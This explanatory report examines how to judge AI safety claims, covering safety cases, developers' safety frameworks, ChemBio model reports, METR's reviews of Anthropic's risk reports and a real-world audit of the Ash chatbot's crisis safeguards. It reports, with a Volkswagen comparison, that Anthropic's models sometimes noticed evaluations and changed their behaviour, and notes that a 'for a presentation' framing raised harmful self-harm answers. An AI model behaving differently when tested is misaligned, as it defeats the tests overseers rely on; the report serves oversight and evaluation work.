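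Developers can easily leave out the argument connecting their evidence to their claim. For example, the operator might claim that its chatbot responds well to teenagers in crisis and offer a harm rate of 2.2% as evidence. Writing out the argument would expose a gap, because it would have to explain why test conversations written by adults are a fair substitute for what teenagers write.

Lee and colleagues also describe a weakness in arguments that a system is "no worse than" the human or automated process it replaces. That process may never have been certified as safe either.

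The strength of the whole case depends on how its claims combine. If a conclusion needs five independent claims to be true and each is 90% likely, there is only a 59% chance that all five are. If any one of several claims would be enough, each added claim makes the case stronger. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), on its August assessment of its own models, uses both structures. It argues that the models are unlikely to have hidden dangerous abilities or severe misalignment (aims that conflict with what their developers intended), and that safeguards would probably contain some of the harm if they did. But every part of the case depends on the claim that the company has thought of the important threats.

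Several tests add little if they share a flaw. Suppose an acceptable system always passes a test, and a dangerous one passes by luck 10% of the time. If a system passes three independent tests, the odds that it is dangerous fall by a factor of 1,000. Now suppose there is a 10% chance of a flaw that would let a dangerous system pass all three. The chance that a dangerous system passes becomes

0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1³ ≈ 0.101

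The odds of danger now fall only about tenfold, and more tests with the same flaw can't lower them further. Someone who started at even odds would still put the chance of danger at 9%, compared with 0.1% if the tests had been independent.

A model that recognises when people are testing it could create such a flaw. *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* (Kumari) reports that Anthropic found its models sometimes noticed an evaluation and changed their behaviour, and said this may happen more often than its researchers can detect. These changes would weaken every test based on the model's behaviour, however many were run.

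Volkswagen's diesel cars had a similar flaw. Their software detected the laboratory emissions test and cut emissions while it ran, so repeating the test would only have produced more passes. Measurements on the road revealed the higher emissions. The equivalent for the crisis feature would be to check real conversations, using different graders and different ways of finding failures.

Even a sound safety case leaves some risk. *Acceptable Misalignment* (2026) argues that using every available safety measure does not make the remaining risk acceptable. That risk also has to be limited and justified, and its assessment has to stay open to revision. By that standard, a reviewer who is told "we did everything we could" still needs to know how much harm is left.

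### Developers' frameworks and model reports

Since 2024, many leading AI companies have published safety frameworks, which are policies for managing catastrophic risks. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored 12 of them on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that combined the best practices from all 12 would have scored 54%.

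The criteria include pairs of thresholds that a reviewer of safeguards would want to see. Each pair has a threshold for danger, such as a score on a test of weapons knowledge, and one for protection, such as how well a filter resists attack. If a model crosses the first, its safeguards have to meet the second, and the company should explain why that keeps the risk within a stated limit. But every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Many used words such as "severe" without a measurable condition.

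Vague wording also makes it hard to tell whether a company has broken a promise. Stelling and colleagues note that California can fine large developers up to $1 million for each violation of their own framework, but it is unclear what would count as a violation if the framework says only that the company "may consider" a pause.

The scores cover what companies promised on paper, and a company might do more or less in practice. The researchers work or worked at SaferAI, a group that campaigns for better risk management, and one of them had proposed the approach behind the criteria. They published quotations and reasons for all 780 scores, so others can check them. The scores describe policies as they stood in 2025. According to a critic whose list thezvi reprints in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the top scorer has since abandoned its commitment to slow down or stop unilaterally if it can't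 show that risks are under control. Its chief executive defended the change as necessary for flexibility.

Model reports, which companies publish about the testing of individual models, contain more evidence than frameworks do. McCaslin and colleagues consulted 23 experts to draw up STREAM, a 28-criterion standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological abilities, and cite medicine's CONSORT guidelines for reporting clinical trials as an example of what such standards can do. The STREAM criteria cover things like the exact model version, the safeguards active during the test, and the result that would have changed the company's conclusion. If details are too dangerous to publish, the company should show them to an independent body and publish that body's statement. A good STREAM score means a report is clear, but the test it describes may still be poor.

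Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied the standard to reports on three models from spring 2025: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Of the 23 applicable criteria, 16 were each met at least partly by at least one report, and no report met the other seven. No report included a sample question, full details of how testers tried to draw out the model's best performance, or a concrete result that would have proved the conclusion wrong.

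Two of their examples show how much a missing detail can matter:

- OpenAI reported that o3 scored 59% on a virology test, exactly the same as the earlier o1. It had used an easier format with one correct answer per question. In the harder format that the test's makers recommend, o3 scored 44% and o1 35%, so the newer model was in fact better.
- Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added scores for human experts, the model beat them on three of six tests and was plausibly level on the other three. The experts had taken a harder version of one test, so that comparison isn't exact.

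All three reviewers had helped write STREAM, though the companies could dispute the scores before publication. The reports came out before the standard existed, so the scores are a baseline for judging later reports.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

An outside reviewer can check a claim more thoroughly if the company shares its internal evidence. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk assessments. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined the company's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July 2026.

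The reviewers' best guess was that the claim was right. But they attributed the low risk mainly to the models' limited abilities, and less to safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

A low level of risk is therefore poor evidence that safeguards work. The risk could also rise as models become more capable, unless the safeguards improve enough to compensate.

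The review also shows why a reader should ask what a company has withheld. Jurkovic and colleagues saw examples that Anthropic had removed from the public version of its report, and these led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

The reviewers were partly independent. They worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and the company had the right to redact or veto their review. It made no redactions, and the reviewers changed no conclusions. When a company can block a review, a critical one is more believable than a favourable one. But readers can't know whether a company with a veto has kept other reviews unpublished.

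METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, was written under better terms. Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR could say whether Anthropic had done so and whether any finding depended on the redacted material. METR also had much more access to internal data. It again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the threshold meant to give early warning.

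Readers still have to rely on the reviewer's judgement for some of this. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said of a related METR report on the company's pace of research, "We redacted a lot", and accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. He argued that the details would help competitors go faster (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). That may be a good reason for secrecy, but reviewers can make their judgement easier to rely on by separating their sources, as METR (2026) did when it listed public and non-public evidence under different headings in an earlier review of Claude Opus 4.6.

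A reviewer can also find the support for a claim inadequate without showing that the claim is false. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the February 2026 edition of the report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low. Anthropic then planned changes, and METR (2026) published its original review beside an updated one, with an appendix on the differences, so readers could see what the criticism had changed.

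### An audit of 20,000 real conversations

Tests before release can't show how a safeguard will perform with real users. *Beyond Simulations* describes an attempt to find out for Ash, the mental health chatbot, which has two layers of safeguards. Its conversational model can recommend a crisis line, and a separate risk detector shows users a banner with crisis resources.

The researchers randomly sampled 20,000 conversations from users who had agreed to share their data for research. An AI judge read each conversation four times, looking for signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm. If the judge flagged a conversation that the detector had missed, two psychologists read it, and a third settled disagreements. In September, one flag in four readings was enough to trigger this review. That gave the psychologists more work than they could sustain, so in December the researchers required three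 flags.

| | September 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations sampled | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Flagged by the AI judge | 576 | 224 |
| Already caught by the detector | 300 | 156 |
| Sent to psychologists | 276 | 68 |
| Suicidal thoughts or self-harm confirmed | 45 | 35 |
| User received no crisis resources | 3 | 0 |

The detector missed all 80 confirmed conversations, but Ash itself gave crisis resources in 77 of them. The three failures all involved self-harm without suicidal intent. The headline failure rate is 0.38%, or three of 800 flagged conversations.

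That figure depends heavily on which total the three failures are divided by. The 800 conversations include 264 in which the psychologists found no risk, so there was nothing for Ash to get wrong.

| Three failures as a share of… | Rate |
|---|---|
| all 20,000 conversations | 0.015% |
| the 800 that the AI judge flagged | 0.38% |
| the 200 or so conversations likely to have involved risk | 1.5% |
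| the 80 that psychologists confirmed | 3.8% |

The researchers define their main measure as the share of confirmed conversations in which the user got no crisis resources, which matches the last row. But 3.8% overstates the whole system's failure rate, because those 80 were the ones the detector had already missed. The 1.5% is probably the fairest estimate. It assumes that 1% of all conversations involved risk, as in a random sample of 600 that the psychologists read without knowing what the judge or detector had decided. Only six conversations in that sample involved risk, so the true failure rate could be anywhere from under 1% to nearly 4%, even before counting any failures that the judge missed.

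Ash gave crisis resources in all six conversations that involved a person at risk. By the rule of three, the researchers put an upper bound of 0.50% on the share of all conversations in which a person at risk got no resources. This bound is correct but sounds more reassuring than it is, because about 99% of conversations involved no risk. With only six at-risk conversations, the failure rate among people at risk could still be as high as 39%.

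The claim improved between versions. In January 2026, *Beyond Simulations* called the three failures "edge cases" rather than true misses, and described 0.38% as a lower bound because psychologists had seen only the flagged conversations. The later version counts all three as failures, includes the random sample, and adds three chatbots to a separate comparison on published test questions. A reviewer should check which version of a paper a company is quoting.

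Four of the six authors work for Slingshot AI, which makes Ash, and the company partly funded a fifth author's research. They reported their failures openly, and the blinded sample protects against bias. But the transcripts are private for good reason, so an outsider can't reread the 264 conversations that the psychologists cleared. A team without ties to the company could reread them under a confidentiality agreement.

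The bigger gap is that the audit has no comparison system without the safeguards. It shows that people at risk usually received crisis resources, but not how many would have received them from an ordinary chatbot. That number might be high, since 17 general chatbots recommended outside help in 99.7% of the scripted conversations that Nepal and colleagues ran. Risk was probably easier to recognise in those scripted users than in Ash's real ones, who sometimes wrote in private codes. The researchers could settle this by replaying the audited conversations, up to the first sign of risk, through a general chatbot and through Ash with each safeguard layer removed.

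The separate comparison does include other models, but it tested Ash's conversational model without the detector or banner. Ash gave potentially harmful answers to 6.2% of requests about self-harm, eating disorders and drugs, compared with 17% to 52% for six general models. This is encouraging, although the 3,000 answers per model came from only 30 prompts, each repeated 100 times, and the reported significance tests treat the answers as independent. When the user added "This is for a presentation", Ash's rate of potentially harmful answers about self-harm rose from 0.4% to 10%.

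The audit is graded "tested". It took place after release, with real users, but it had no comparison group, which the grade "shown in use" requires.

### When evidence expires

Traditional safety cases assume that the approved system stays the same until its next formal review. Lee and colleagues point out that updates to a supplier's model break that assumption. For the crisis feature, an update could change the harm rate both with and without the feature, so the operator has to retest both versions. To show that the new chatbot's harm rate is no more than one percentage point above the old 2.2%, the operator would need about 3,400 conversations on each, which is too many for every small update. A reasonable compromise would be to run a short fixed test after every update and the full comparison after a major one.

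A result can also stop holding when the users change, even if the product stays the same. The feature's average benefit was measured when 80% of risky conversations were in English. If the operator expanded abroad and that share fell to 50%, the overall harm rate would be 3.25% with the feature and 4% without it, a reduction of 19% instead of 45%. Below about 29% English, the feature would raise the overall harm rate.

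The simplest failure is a safeguard that isn't running. According to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a personal blog, Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in a classifier and revised a past rating of its chemical and biological risk as a result. A test of the classifier would not have revealed the gap, because it measures what happens when the classifier is on. At 1,000 risky conversations a day, an unnoticed eleven-month outage of the operator's crisis feature would lead to about 6,000 more conversations containing a harmful reply.

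The operator can guard against this with little effort by sending an artificial crisis message through the live system every hour and alerting an engineer if the feature doesn't respond. It should also keep a log of when the feature was on, for which users and on which model. Reviewers can then match each claim to the period its evidence covers.

Any published claim should list the events that would void it. For the crisis feature, these would include a new underlying model, a new language or age group, a change to the detector, and any period in which the hourly check failed. After any of these, the claim returns to "proposed" for the affected version or users until the operator has tested them.
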